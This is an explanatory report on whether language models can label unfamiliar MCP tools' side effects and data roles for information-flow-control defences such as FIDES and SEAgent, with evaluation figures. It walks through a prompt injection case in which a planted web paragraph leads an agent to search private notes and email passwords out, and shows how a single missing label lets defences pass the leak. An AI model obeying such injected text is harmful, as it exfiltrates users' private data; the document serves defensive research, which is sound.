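# Can language models reliably infer the side effects and data roles of unfamiliar tools?

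## Tools, declarations and why an agent's defences need them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that does something the model cannot do by producing text alone, such as searching a folder or sending an email. Several defences for agents work only if someone has stated in advance whether each tool returns private data, brings in text that a stranger could have written, changes anything, or sends data out. Together, these statements about a tool form its declaration, and each one is a label. So far developers have mostly written declarations by hand, but a language model might be able to write them for tools it has never seen, using documentation, source code or observed runs. The model's reliability matters because one wrong label can switch a defence off without any visible sign.

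### How an agent calls a tool

The usual route from a tool to an agent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that the user runs, the client, connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's July 2026 release, sets out the exchange. The client asks for the list of tools. The server replies with a definition of each one: a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. A weather server might send this:

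```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "city": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The server may add annotations, which are optional hints about behaviour, though the standard has clients distrust them unless they trust the server.

The client places the definitions in the model's prompt beside the user's request. If the user asks whether to take an umbrella to Leeds, the model compares the request with the definitions and produces a short structured output that names get_forecast and gives "Leeds" as the city. The model runs nothing itself. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary deterministic program inside the client reads that output, contacts the server, adds the server's reply to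 the conversation and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers the user.

Neither the model nor the user normally sees the code behind a tool, which may run on a stranger's machine. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool called write_file, whose description mentions only writing content to a file. The code also reports the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics module, which nobody could learn from the definition. For a company with closed source code, even this small report may be a leak. Applications today have to trust tool descriptions, which can be vague, misleading or out of date.

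### What a declaration records

A side effect is any change that a tool call makes beyond returning a result. The new file and the metrics report are both side effects of write_file.

Other labels give the tool's data role, meaning its place in the flow of data. A *sensitive source* returns private or confidential data. An *untrusted source* returns text that an outsider could have written. An *external sink* can carry data to someone outside the user's control. A tool may have several of these roles or none.

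A tool can work as designed and still be an untrusted source. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that fetches websites when an attacker controls what is on the page, and another that lists recent payments, including the messages that strangers attach to small transfers.

Five invented tools will serve as examples throughout.

| Tool | Published description | Side effect | Data role |
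|---|---|---|---|
| search_notes | "Search the user's private notes" | None | Sensitive source |
| fetch_url | "Fetch a web page" | None on the user's machine | Untrusted source and external sink |
| send_email | "Send an email from the user's account" | Sends a message | External sink |
| get_forecast | "Get the weather forecast for a city" | None | None |
| sync_workspace | "Sync workspace data" | Unclear | Unclear |

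fetch_url has two data roles because it brings in outside text and also sends the address to whoever runs the web server. If the address contains a password, that person receives it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that people generally accept a fetch from a public site unless the address itself contains confidential data. The table gives get_forecast no data role on the assumption that the user trusts the weather service and that a city name reveals nothing sensitive.

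The description of sync_workspace, "Sync workspace data", gives too little information to declare what the tool does. It could equally describe a tool that downloads a colleague's changes, one that uploads the whole folder to another company, or one that deletes local files missing from the remote copy. Each would need a different declaration.

### A leak in three calls

Prompt injection is text placed in data that an agent reads, in order to make the agent act against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about a conference.

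1. The agent calls fetch_url. Far down the page, an attacker has written a paragraph that tells AI assistants to look up the reader's passwords and email them to a certain address.
2. The model takes the paragraph for an instruction and calls search_notes, which returns the passwords.
3. The model calls send_email, and the passwords go to the attacker.

Every tool worked as described. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave the common name to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog concluded that risk should therefore be assessed for the whole session. The safety of an email search tool depends on what it is combined with, and users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session.

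Training or instructing a model to ignore such paragraphs helps. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that modern models are good at resisting obvious attempts, but that the agent "only has to be wrong once".

### How information flow control uses a declaration

Information flow control takes the decision away from the model. It labels data by origin and blocks forbidden movements, whatever the model has come to believe. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built under the name FIDES, every piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When data mix, the result takes the stricter label on each side. The symbol for this operation is ⊔, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. In simplified form,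 the result of calling a tool *f* gets the label

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ label(everything *f* reads)

The software can work out the labels of the call and its arguments from the conversation so far. It cannot work out what *f* reads, so it takes that from the declaration. A sensitive source contributes H and an untrusted source contributes U.

Before each tool call, the software checks a policy, and Costa and colleagues give two basic ones. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent out only if every recipient may read them. A deployer can require calls to satisfy both policies or just one of the two. The second option lets users send their own private notes to an outsider, as long as no untrusted text has influenced the call.

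In the more lenient setting, the same attack runs with one label pair for the whole conversation. The pair starts at (T, L), becomes (U, L) after fetch_url, and becomes (U, H) after search_notes. The declaration marks send_email as an external sink, so the software checks the call. It finds untrusted influence together with secret data bound for an unauthorised reader, and refuses the call even if the model has been completely fooled.

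The method does well in tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated attacks on agents, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when given appropriate policies. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES. Zhong and colleagues report that their own system stopped every attack that violated a policy on the same benchmark, and lost about 2% of task performance. But Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration, including tool descriptions, is trustworthy, and the software enforces the labels it receives even if they are wrong.

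### One label missing, one label too many

Removing any one of three labels from the declarations is enough to let the leak through. If search_notes is no longer labelled a sensitive source, the conversation stays at (U, L), and the software treats the passwords as public and allows the email. If fetch_url is no longer labelled an untrusted source, the conversation is at (T, H), and the software treats the email as the user's own decision. If send_email is no longer labelled an external sink, the software runs no check.

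Enforcing both policies protects against some missing labels. The integrity policy catches the unlabelled search_notes, and the confidentiality policy catches the unlabelled fetch_url, but neither catches the unlabelled send_email. The stricter setting also means a basic agent could no longer email anyone a summary of a web page without approval.

Much depends on how the software treats unlabelled tools by default. When Microsoft added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents in May 2026, the announcement warned that an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, which is the worst assumption for security. Microsoft's FIDES documentation gives a different default, untrusted and public, and describes it as failing closed, but this is true only for integrity. An unlabelled sensitive source still counts as public, so a limit on confidentiality will not stop its data from leaving.

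The opposite error blocks legitimate tasks. Suppose get_forecast is wrongly labelled "sensitive source", and a user asks the agent to read a public page about a walking route, check the weather and email both to a friend. The page moves the conversation to (U, L), the forecast moves it to (U, H), and the software refuses the email although nothing in it is private. Labels only get stricter as data mix, so everything the agent does after checking the weather also counts as secret. Zhong and colleagues call this needless spread of strict labels "label creep".

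In practice the software often asks the user for approval instead of refusing. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve roughly 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. A surplus label therefore probably weakens security somewhat too, because it adds pointless requests that make the user more likely to miss a real one.

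For a few tools, no fixed declaration fits. A shell tool runs any command the model writes, so a declaration cautious enough for the dangerous commands would be too cautious for most others. Kim and colleagues built a shell that monitors the files and network addresses each command touches, instead of trying to predict what the command will do. On office-style tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

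### Why people want a model to write the labels

There are too many tools for people to check by hand. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the source code of public servers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted live servers in November 2026 and found 98,542 that listed their tools to anyone who asked, for a total of about 1.18 million tools. At five minutes a tool, one person would need about 55 working years to check the larger collection.

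No single user needs all of those declarations, and someone with a few dozen tools could label them in an afternoon. But those labels can go out of date, because a server can change its tools at any time. A declaration for one tool also does not carry over to another that does the same job with different code. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers just for sending email through Gmail, written in several programming languages, some updated recently and some untouched for more than a year. Adam and colleagues describe manual specifications as laborious to create and hard to keep up to date. New servers are also becoming easier to produce. Stein (2026) estimates in *How are AI agents used?* that AI assistants helped to write 62% of new servers in February 2026.

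Pouryousef and colleagues ran into missing declarations themselves when they wanted to call only tools that change nothing. They accepted a tool if its server had annotated it as read-only or, where that annotation was missing, if its name contained a verb for reading. After they applied further safety conditions, 39.3% of the tools remained, and about a third of those had qualified by name alone. Checking names was a sensible shortcut for a survey, but it is a weak basis for security because a tool called read_report passes whether or not its code also sends the report somewhere.

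### How to score a labeller

A language model can read a tool's definition in seconds, and its code too if that is available. An evaluator checks the model's labels against gold labels, which are treated as correct for scoring. Gold labels usually come from people, who can also be wrong.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 tools, and by the gold labels 8 of them are sensitive sources. A model labels 10 tools as sensitive sources, and 6 of those labels are correct. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Recall is the share of actual sensitive sources that the model labelled as such, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. The 4 incorrect labels will block legitimate work or trigger needless requests for approval. Because of the 2 missing labels, the defence will treat some private data as public.

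Accuracy can hide missing labels. If only 3 tools in 100 are sensitive sources, a labeller that never assigns that label still matches the gold labels on 97 tools, but its recall is zero. High recall can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one unlabelled sensitive source. If a labeller catches each sensitive source with 95% probability and its mistakes are independent, an agent with twenty such sources has a 64% chance of having at least one unlabelled.

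## Deciding which labels a tool needs

Before writing gold labels, someone has to decide what a tool's declaration should record. Developers of agent systems have made different, incompatible choices. Most label sets record whether a tool changes anything, but they differ in how they treat private data, text from outsiders and the places data can go, which are the three things information flow control depends on.

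### MCP's four hints

An MCP server can attach four true-or-false hints about behaviour to each tool. The hints date from the March 2025 revision of the standard. Nuri confirms in the developer's guide *MCP Tool Annotations* (2025, updated to October 2026) that the current revision keeps the same hints and defaults.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
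| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite data, and does not only add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The hints destructiveHint and idempotentHint matter only for tools that are not read-only. A client that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and reach the outside world. Some clients don't follow the defaults. Nuri found that the code editor VS Code lets users review an open-world tool's output only if the server has explicitly set openWorldHint to true. Most of the clients Nuri checked skip the confirmation request for tools marked read-only, and none acts on idempotentHint by default.

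Model Context Protocol deliberately has only four annotations. It suggests asking what a client would do differently if it received a new annotation. The existing four meet this standard because they help a client decide when to ask for confirmation, when to retry and when to distrust a result.

None of the four hints indicates whether the returned data are private. A calculator and a password store on the user's own machine would both be read-only and closed-world. Nuri gives a real case from a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The server's read-only tool configuration_view returns the user's configuration file, including credentials. The March 2026 post on the MCP blog gives an example of a useful rule: block open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data. A client cannot apply that rule from the hints alone, because they do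 not show which sessions have accessed private data.

openWorldHint also joins two different risks. A tool that brings in strangers' text and a tool that sends data to strangers both count as open-world. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post dated 13 March, discussed separating them with a new egressHint for tools that can transmit data outside the system.

Developers also disagree on what counts as outside. At GitHub, *Add open world hints for tools*, by omgitsads, proposed openWorldHint for tools that return user-generated content, so that clients can warn people about it. Nuri sets it on a tool that lists the software installed on a cluster, because the cluster is an external system, but calls this a judgement call. According to Nuri, OpenAI's guidance for plugins does not treat a private workspace as open-world merely because someone else hosts it. To fill in openWorldHint, a model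 therefore needs information on which of these meanings the client will use.

### Labels for privacy and trust

Research systems come closer to what information flow control needs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which records how information passes between tools and checks each new call against rules that refer to five attributes of a tool.

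| Attribute | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | Whether the tool works on the local machine, an outside service or a device such as a door lock |
| Action | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | Whether it retrieves information, modifies something or triggers an event such as a payment |
| Sensitivity | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | How much harm the operation could do |
| Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | Whether the output may contain malicious text |
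| Privacy | GENERAL, PERSONAL | Whether the output contains sensitive personal information |

PERSONAL roughly corresponds to a sensitive source and UNFILTERED to an untrusted source, so this scheme separates the password store from the calculator. But it has no value that marks an external sink, since EXTERNAL covers both a tool that reads a bank balance and one that posts to a public website. Ji and colleagues describe a tool's operation and output but not its arguments, because an attacker may control the arguments. As a result, their rule against stealing data by email has to name send_email. The rule would not cover an unfamiliar tool that uploads files until somebody added that tool.

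Sensitivity is hard to assign because the published criteria for HIGH are narrower than the instructions for SEAgent's labelling model. The criteria reserve HIGH for operations that may cause irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to the user, while the instructions also include any tool that reads the user's private data. The email rule applies only if the source is both PERSONAL and HIGH. Someone who followed the published criteria could reasonably label a tool that reads the user's diary as PERSONAL and MODERATE, and the rule would then not stop the diary from being emailed.

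*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending MCP so that servers supply at least three labels for every tool: its capabilities, such as read-only or execute; the confidentiality of its data; and whether its outputs are verified or untrusted. A capability label can directly mark a tool as an external sink, so a client could block all private data from reaching any tool tagged "external_write". A label can also take the value "unsure", which could trigger a request for confirmation. This option is useful for a model labelling unfamiliar tools, because a yes-or-no label forces it to guess.

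They tested the rules but assumed the labels were correct. They described a calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking formal models, and searched all its possible runs up to a fixed length. Without rules, the search quickly found private data leaking into an outside email. With rules and confirmation steps, it found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants.

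### Where the proposals to extend MCP stand

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. In March 2026 the MCP project listed five that would add annotations or something close to them. Three concerned a single hint each: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. By April there were six, and the project's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to consider them together. The group is led by one person from GitHub and one from OpenAI, and it can only make recommendations. According to Nuri, no new hint had been accepted into the standard by October.

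SEP-1913, a draft proposal on trust and sensitivity, would do most to fill the gap. It mainly proposes labeling the result of a call as well as the tool. The labels on a result could indicate sensitive data, private data, open-world content and suspected malicious activity, along with where the data came from. A search that returns several items could label each one separately. As an agent works, sensitivity could rise but never fall, much as labels combine in FIDES.

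Labels on results are useful when a server has information that its tool definitions don't include. An email server, for example, can label a colleague's message differently from a stranger's, while a single label for the inbox has to cover both. But a label that arrives with the result comes too late to stop a deletion or a leak, so the client still needs sinks and side effects declared before the call. Experimental code for SEP-1913, submitted by kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, moves in this direction by having servers also declare where inputs and outputs go and how severe the outcome could be.

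Until the standard changes, developers can put their own labels in a free-form metadata field. Ordinary clients will ignore them, so this helps mainly where one organisation runs both the server and the client.

### Tools that read and send at once

fetch_url is both an untrusted source and an external sink, and the tool labels in SEAgent show how awkward that combination is. For a similar tool that opens web pages, the human annotators chose EXECUTE and MODERATE, while the labelling model chose READ and LOW. SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection refuses consequential calls after the agent has read unfiltered outside text, where "consequential" means WRITE or EXECUTE with at least MODERATE sensitivity. With the model's labels, an injected instruction could make the agent open an address that contains private data. With the human labels, the rule as written would stop the agent from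 opening a second web page in the same round of work. Neither pair of labels gives a sensible result, because the scheme cannot express "reads, but discloses its arguments".

A web search raises a milder version of the problem. The search company receives the query, including any diagnosis in it, but an attacker who planted an instruction on a web page would not normally see the query. With fetch_url, the attacker can write the address and so choose who receives the data.

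Strictly speaking, every call to a remote server discloses its arguments to the operator. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users the inputs before a call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Its July 2026 revision also allows some arguments in HTTP headers, where network intermediaries can read them, and advises developers not to send passwords or personal data this way. But if every remote tool counted as an external sink, an agent that had read one private note could call very few tools without approval. A labelling guide therefore has to specify whether the label covers tools that send data to a fixed, reputable recipient, or only tools whose arguments can select the recipient.

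### Contacts, inboxes and shells

An inbox is both private and untrusted, since anyone can send the user an email. A contact list is just as private, but the user wrote most of it. Researchers have given contacts opposite trust labels. Ji and colleagues marked the contact search in AgentDojo PERSONAL and UNFILTERED, the same as the inbox. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), which presents a defence that learns an agent's normal behaviour from past runs, treats a tool that returns contacts as trusted because the email program manages that data itself. Its scheme sorts tools into those that act, those that retrieve trusted data and those that retrieve untrusted data, with no label for privacy.

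Contacts can reasonably be labelled either trusted or untrusted. If an address book adds senders automatically, a stranger can put a few words in the name field. But under SEAgent's published labels and rules, which treat contacts as untrusted, an agent that looked up a colleague's address could not then email that colleague. In Ji and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, no attack succeeded, but they measured the effect on ordinary tasks with other benchmarks. The AgentDojo result therefore doesn't show how much ordinary work these cautious labels would block.

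A shell can play every role, since one command may print a private file, download a page or upload a folder. SEAgent allows only one value per attribute, and the human annotators labelled a terminal tool LOCAL, EXECUTE, HIGH, UNFILTERED and GENERAL. A private file that the terminal prints does not trigger the rule against emailing personal data, because the terminal is labelled GENERAL. A malicious page that it downloads does not trigger the rule against prompt injection, because that rule covers only EXTERNAL sources and the terminal is labelled LOCAL. The scheme would have to allow several values per attribute to cover every role.

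### Labels that depend on an argument

Some tools do very different things depending on their arguments. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of manage_files, which reads or deletes a file depending on its "action" argument. Because the tool's annotation is fixed, it has to cover deletion, so a client asks for confirmation even when the call would only read a file.

SEP-1862 would add a request called tools/resolve. The client would send the tool's name and the arguments it intends to use, and the server would reply with a definition for that call. For manage_files with the action "read", the reply would set readOnlyHint to true and destructiveHint to false. Clients that do not use tools/resolve would fall back on the fixed annotations. The proposal has been a sponsored draft since February 2026. One reviewer asked what should happen if the reply also contained a different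 input schema, which could make the intended arguments invalid.

The exchange works less well for external sinks. To find out whether a call would disclose its arguments, the client has to send them to the server. If the server's operator is the outsider who would receive them, the client has leaked the data just by asking. A client could avoid this by working out the answer locally or by leaving out the sensitive arguments.

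Nuri recommends the simpler remedy of splitting the tool. Separate read_file and delete_file tools can each have an accurate fixed label. But developers cannot split every tool. A tool that opens code repositories returns private data for some and public data for others, and send_email may send a message to a spouse or a stranger. For these cases, SEAgent's rules can inspect an argument, for example to check whether an email address belongs to a trusted domain. The declaration then records that send_email is a possible sink, and the rule specifies which recipients are acceptable.

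### Labels that depend on the deployment

SEAgent's false alarms show that a label can fit its definition and still be wrong for the people using it. Ji and colleagues adapted API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and 214 tasks, to measure false alarms on ordinary tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which needed at least three tools. The false alarm rate for tasks of that kind was 5.13%. In each case the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Wikipedia was labeled UNFILTERED, so the rule against prompt injection blocked the second step.

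Ji and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could be labelled TRUSTED in a real deployment. That would remove the false alarms, but it conflicts with their labelling instructions, which classify everything published directly on public channels as UNFILTERED. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so an attacker could place an instruction in one. A clinic might accept this risk because its agent only looks up common conditions, while a bank might not. If the clinic used a checked offline copy, TRUSTED would be correct under the original definition.

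It would be cleaner to keep the UNFILTERED label and change the rule, either to make the clinic's agent ask for approval after reading Wikipedia or to let it perform certain steps without approval. The rule would then reflect how much risk the clinic accepts. The label would still record who can write the text, so a second deployer with different rules could use it too.

Privacy is harder to separate from policy in this way. In the calendar example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and gives the appointment as the reason in an email to a colleague. No attacker is involved. Doshi and colleagues propose that event details should be visible only to the people attending. Under this rule, an event's title may go to one recipient but not another, and the software can decide this only when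 it knows the event and the recipient. A fixed label on the calendar tool can mark its output as possibly private, but it can't specify who may read each event.

### Gold labels for the five tools

The gold labels below assume an ordinary personal assistant. The notes are on the user's machine and the user wrote them. The user trusts the weather service, and fetch_url reaches only public pages.

| Tool | Gold labels | MCP hints | Where careful people could disagree |
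|---|---|---|---|
| search_notes | No side effect; sensitive source | Read-only, closed-world | Also an untrusted source if notes include web clippings or text from other people |
| fetch_url | No side effect on the user's machine; untrusted source and external sink | Read-only, open-world | Has a side effect if opening a link can confirm a subscription |
| send_email | Sends a message; external sink | Not read-only, not destructive, open-world | Not an external sink if it can write only to colleagues |
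| get_forecast | No side effect; no data role | Read-only, open-world | An external sink if the city reveals private travel plans |
| sync_workspace | Unsure | All defaults | Could receive every label until someone has better evidence |

fetch_url and get_forecast have the same MCP hints, although an attacker could use the first to bring in instructions and carry out data. send_email counts as non-destructive because it only adds a message, even though nobody can reliably take an email back. The post of 13 March proposed a separate reversibleHint for that distinction.

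The label for get_forecast also depends on the form of its output. A temperature that must be a number cannot contain an instruction, but a free-text description of the weather can. If the tool returns free text, someone who does not trust the weather service would label it an untrusted source. For sync_workspace, one labeller might write "unsure" and another might assume the worst. Assuming the worst is safer during use, but as a gold label it would penalise a model for answering "unsure" when the description is too vague.

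Disagreements of this sort also occur within a single project. In the sample answer in the instructions for SEAgent's labelling model, a note-reading tool is GENERAL with LOW sensitivity, but in the final labels, a tool that searches the user's Evernote notes is PERSONAL with HIGH sensitivity. The human annotators marked saved Amazon addresses UNFILTERED and saved Amazon payment methods TRUSTED, though users normally enter both themselves. They also gave different integrity labels to two tools that report a user's investment holdings. Differences in the tools' documentation may explain some of these choices, but a model that applied one consistent principle would still be marked wrong on one tool in each pair.

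### What "accurate" can mean

Some labels describe what a tool's code does, such as deleting files or contacting another computer, and these can be factually wrong. Whether outsiders can write the text that a tool returns is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the deployment, since the same notes tool may hold one person's diary or a whole company's shared pages. Other labels are partly policy choices, such as whether a city name is sensitive or a search company counts as an outsider. For these labels, an accuracy score measures agreement with the people who chose the policy.

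A fair test has to give the model the same information as the people who write the gold labels. Both need a written guide that describes the deployment, defines "private" and "outsider", and allows a tool to have several data roles. Two people should label the tools separately, before either sees the model's answers. Suppose they label 100 tools and disagree on 10. A model that copies the first person exactly will score 100% against that person and 90% against the second, even though its understanding of the tools is the same. To avoid this problem, an evaluator can score the 90 agreed tools on their own and list the other 10 with the reason for each dispute.

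Evaluators should count "unsure" answers separately, because a labeller that gives this answer for every tool never assigns a wrong label but leaves the user to label them all. If another labeller assigns labels to 70 tools out of 100 and gets 68 right, the evaluator should report the 30 "unsure" answers alongside the 97% accuracy on the rest.

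## Labelling a tool from its name, description and schema

A tool's definition is the easiest evidence to obtain, because an MCP client receives the name, description and input schema before it makes any call. A labeller that reads only definitions can label tools whose code is private or that would be risky to run. Four experiments have compared a language model's labels with people's labels for tools described in roughly this way. Where the published figures allow a count, the models identified nearly all the tools that people considered risky, but they also labelled many others as risky.

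### What the model receives and returns

The procedure is much the same in each experiment. A program collects the tool definitions, puts them in a prompt with definitions of the labels, and has the model answer in a fixed, machine-readable format. The details differ in ways that can change the labels.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave the model all of a server's tools at once. Their system, MCP-SEC, connects to each server as a client to collect the definitions. Seeing the whole server can help the model interpret a terse description. The read_file tool on a server called Filesystem has the description "Reads the entire content of a specified file as UTF-8 text", which doesn't specify whose file it is. The model summarised this as "Reads local file contents". It must have inferred "local", probably from the rest of the server.

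Ji and colleagues gave their labelling model one tool at a time but included more about it: the name, a summary, the parameters, the return values and the possible errors. Return values help identify sensitive sources. MCP servers may omit the form of the output, so a labeller working on ordinary MCP tools will often have less information. Stein supplied one tool with the server's name, its description and a summary of its README file, the page that introduces a software project.

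MCP-SEC uses three labels that closely match the data roles: "external ingestion" for untrusted sources, "privacy access" for sensitive sources, and "network access" for tools that can send arbitrary text to an outside address. A tool can have several labels or none, but no label covers deleting or changing things. Under the prompt's cues, the model should consider external ingestion for a tool that takes a web address and returns arbitrary text, and both privacy access and network access for a tool that reads a file and uploads it.

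For each tool, MCP-SEC's model returns the original description, a short summary, its reasoning and its labels. Ji and colleagues' model returns five labels followed by an explanation. Stein's returns only a number, such as 3.3 for running code, or "None" if the tool's purpose is unclear. The order can matter because a language model writes its answer from start to finish, so its stated reasons can influence the labels only if they come first. The order matters less for OpenAI's o1, which Ji and colleagues used, because it reasons before it starts its answer.

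The fourth experiment is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan built a proxy that sits between the agent and the server and uses a model to label each tool when it first appears. The model can choose several of ten action types, including "delete", "send" and "spend". It also records whether the tool handles any of five kinds of sensitive data and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. If the model's confidence is low or its output is invalid, the proxy asks the user before running the tool.

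### High recall and many surplus labels

Zhao and colleagues ran MCP-SEC on 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers, which they found through two hosting sites and a public list. They included only servers that a standard command can install and start. Three reviewers checked the model's labels and set the gold labels by majority vote.

| MCP-SEC label | Data role | Precision | Recall | Missed per 1,000 real cases | Surplus per 1,000 real cases |
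|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Untrusted source | 86.5% | 99.2% | 8 | 155 |
| Privacy access | Sensitive source | 85.4% | 95.8% | 42 | 164 |
| Network access | External sink | 81.1% | 99.6% | 4 | 232 |

The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall. If 1,000 tools have network access, the model finds 996 and misses 4. It also wrongly gives the label to 232 other tools. Surplus labels outnumber missing ones for all three roles, by about 4 to 1 for privacy access and almost 60 to 1 for network access.

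The labels probably explain much of this. They cover what a tool could be used for, and a tool's definition rarely rules a use out. For example, a description of a tool that lists team documents is unlikely to mention that outsiders cannot edit them. The network access label is especially hard to limit. One tool that Zhao and colleagues accepted under it creates a folder in a user's collection on Discogs, a music database. The folder's name could in principle contain a stolen password. But if that is enough to qualify, almost any tool that writes to an online service might qualify too, and the model and the reviewers could easily disagree about which tools do.

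The cues in the prompt also encourage the model to add labels. That suited Zhao and colleagues, who went on to test the tools live. A surplus label only meant some extra testing, while a missed tool would have dropped out of the study. The text-based stage left 5,666 tools, 46% of the total, classed as potentially risky. An agent's defences would have no live-testing stage, so surplus labels would lead to blocked tasks and requests for the user's approval.

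The recall figures are less reliable than the precision figures. The reviewers read the model's summary, reasoning and proposed labels, with the original description available for reference, and marked the model's answer as correct or incorrect rather than labelling the tools from scratch. Someone who has just read a plausible argument for a label is more likely to accept it, which may have raised the precision figures. A missing label is even easier to overlook, because the reviewer has no claim to check. The true recall could therefore be well below the overall 98% that Zhao and colleagues report.

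Their published example of a tool called unified_search shows the information a reviewer had. The original description names Google Scholar, Google web search and YouTube as sources. The model shortened this to "Unified search over multiple connected data sources", which could equally describe a search of the user's own accounts. It labelled the tool external ingestion, reasoning that the tool can retrieve a broad range of information. The label is correct, but the reason is poor, since the tool is an untrusted source because strangers write the pages it finds.

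The reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They had all seen the same answers from the model, which should have made agreement easier. The final results contain at least one apparent error. A table lists nine tools on a Hacker News server as network access and none as external ingestion, but the text groups the server with platforms that mainly bring in outside content.

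### Scores against independent human labels

Ji and colleagues kept the two sets of labels apart. They gave o1 and human annotators the same information on tools from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and each side labelled them independently. Ji and colleagues put the number of tools at 80, though their published table of labels contains 79. They reported the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two labellers:

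κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For privacy, the model's label matched the annotators' on 74 of the 79 tools, or 93.7%. The annotators labelled 42 tools PERSONAL and the model labelled 45 PERSONAL, so chance alone would produce 50.4% agreement. Kappa is therefore about 0.87.

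| Attribute | Kappa | Labels that differ, out of 79 | How the model's labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 0 | No differences |
| Action | 0.89 | 5 | Four WRITE and one READ where people chose EXECUTE |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 6 | Five higher and one lower |
| Integrity | 0.92 | 3 | All UNFILTERED where people chose TRUSTED |
| Privacy | 0.87 | 5 | Four PERSONAL where people chose GENERAL, and one the reverse |

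Ji and colleagues also report an overall kappa of 0.95. This is higher than four of the five kappas for individual attributes because pooling the attributes lowers the agreement expected by chance. The model matched the annotators on 376 of 395 labels, or 95%. But the 19 mismatches were spread across 17 tools, so only 62 of the 79 declarations, or 78%, matched on every label.

As in MCP-SEC, the model's errors were mostly over-labels. If the human labels are correct, the model found 41 of the 42 tools that return personal data and wrongly included 4 others, for a recall of 98% and a precision of 91%. It found all 45 tools with unfiltered output and wrongly included 3 others. The annotators had not seen the model's answers, so the over-labelling is not just a result of how Zhao and colleagues' reviewers worked. The model's instructions to be cautious about calling any output TRUSTED may have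 contributed to it.

Where the model and the annotators disagreed, Ji and colleagues used the human label. Many of these 19 corrections make no difference to SEAgent. For example, its main rule against prompt injection treats WRITE and EXECUTE alike, so four of the corrections to "action" don't affect that rule. The corrections to two tools matter more. The model's labels would have exempted the tool that opens web pages from that rule. The model also labelled the tool that updates a Facebook profile GENERAL, while the annotators judged that its output contains personal data. With the model's label, SEAgent's rule against emailing personal data would not have covered that output.

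In another case, the model's label may have been better than the annotators'. Both labelled a tool that reads events from a shared calendar as PERSONAL, but the annotators rated its sensitivity LOW and the model rated it HIGH. The model's rating fits the labelling instructions. Under the annotators' rating, the rule against emailing personal data would not cover the shared calendar, because that rule applies only to data rated HIGH.

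These results come from tools that are easy to label. They have names such as GmailReadEmail and VenmoWithdrawMoney, and o1 would have known these services from its training. A model labelling an unfamiliar tool from an unknown developer would not have this help.

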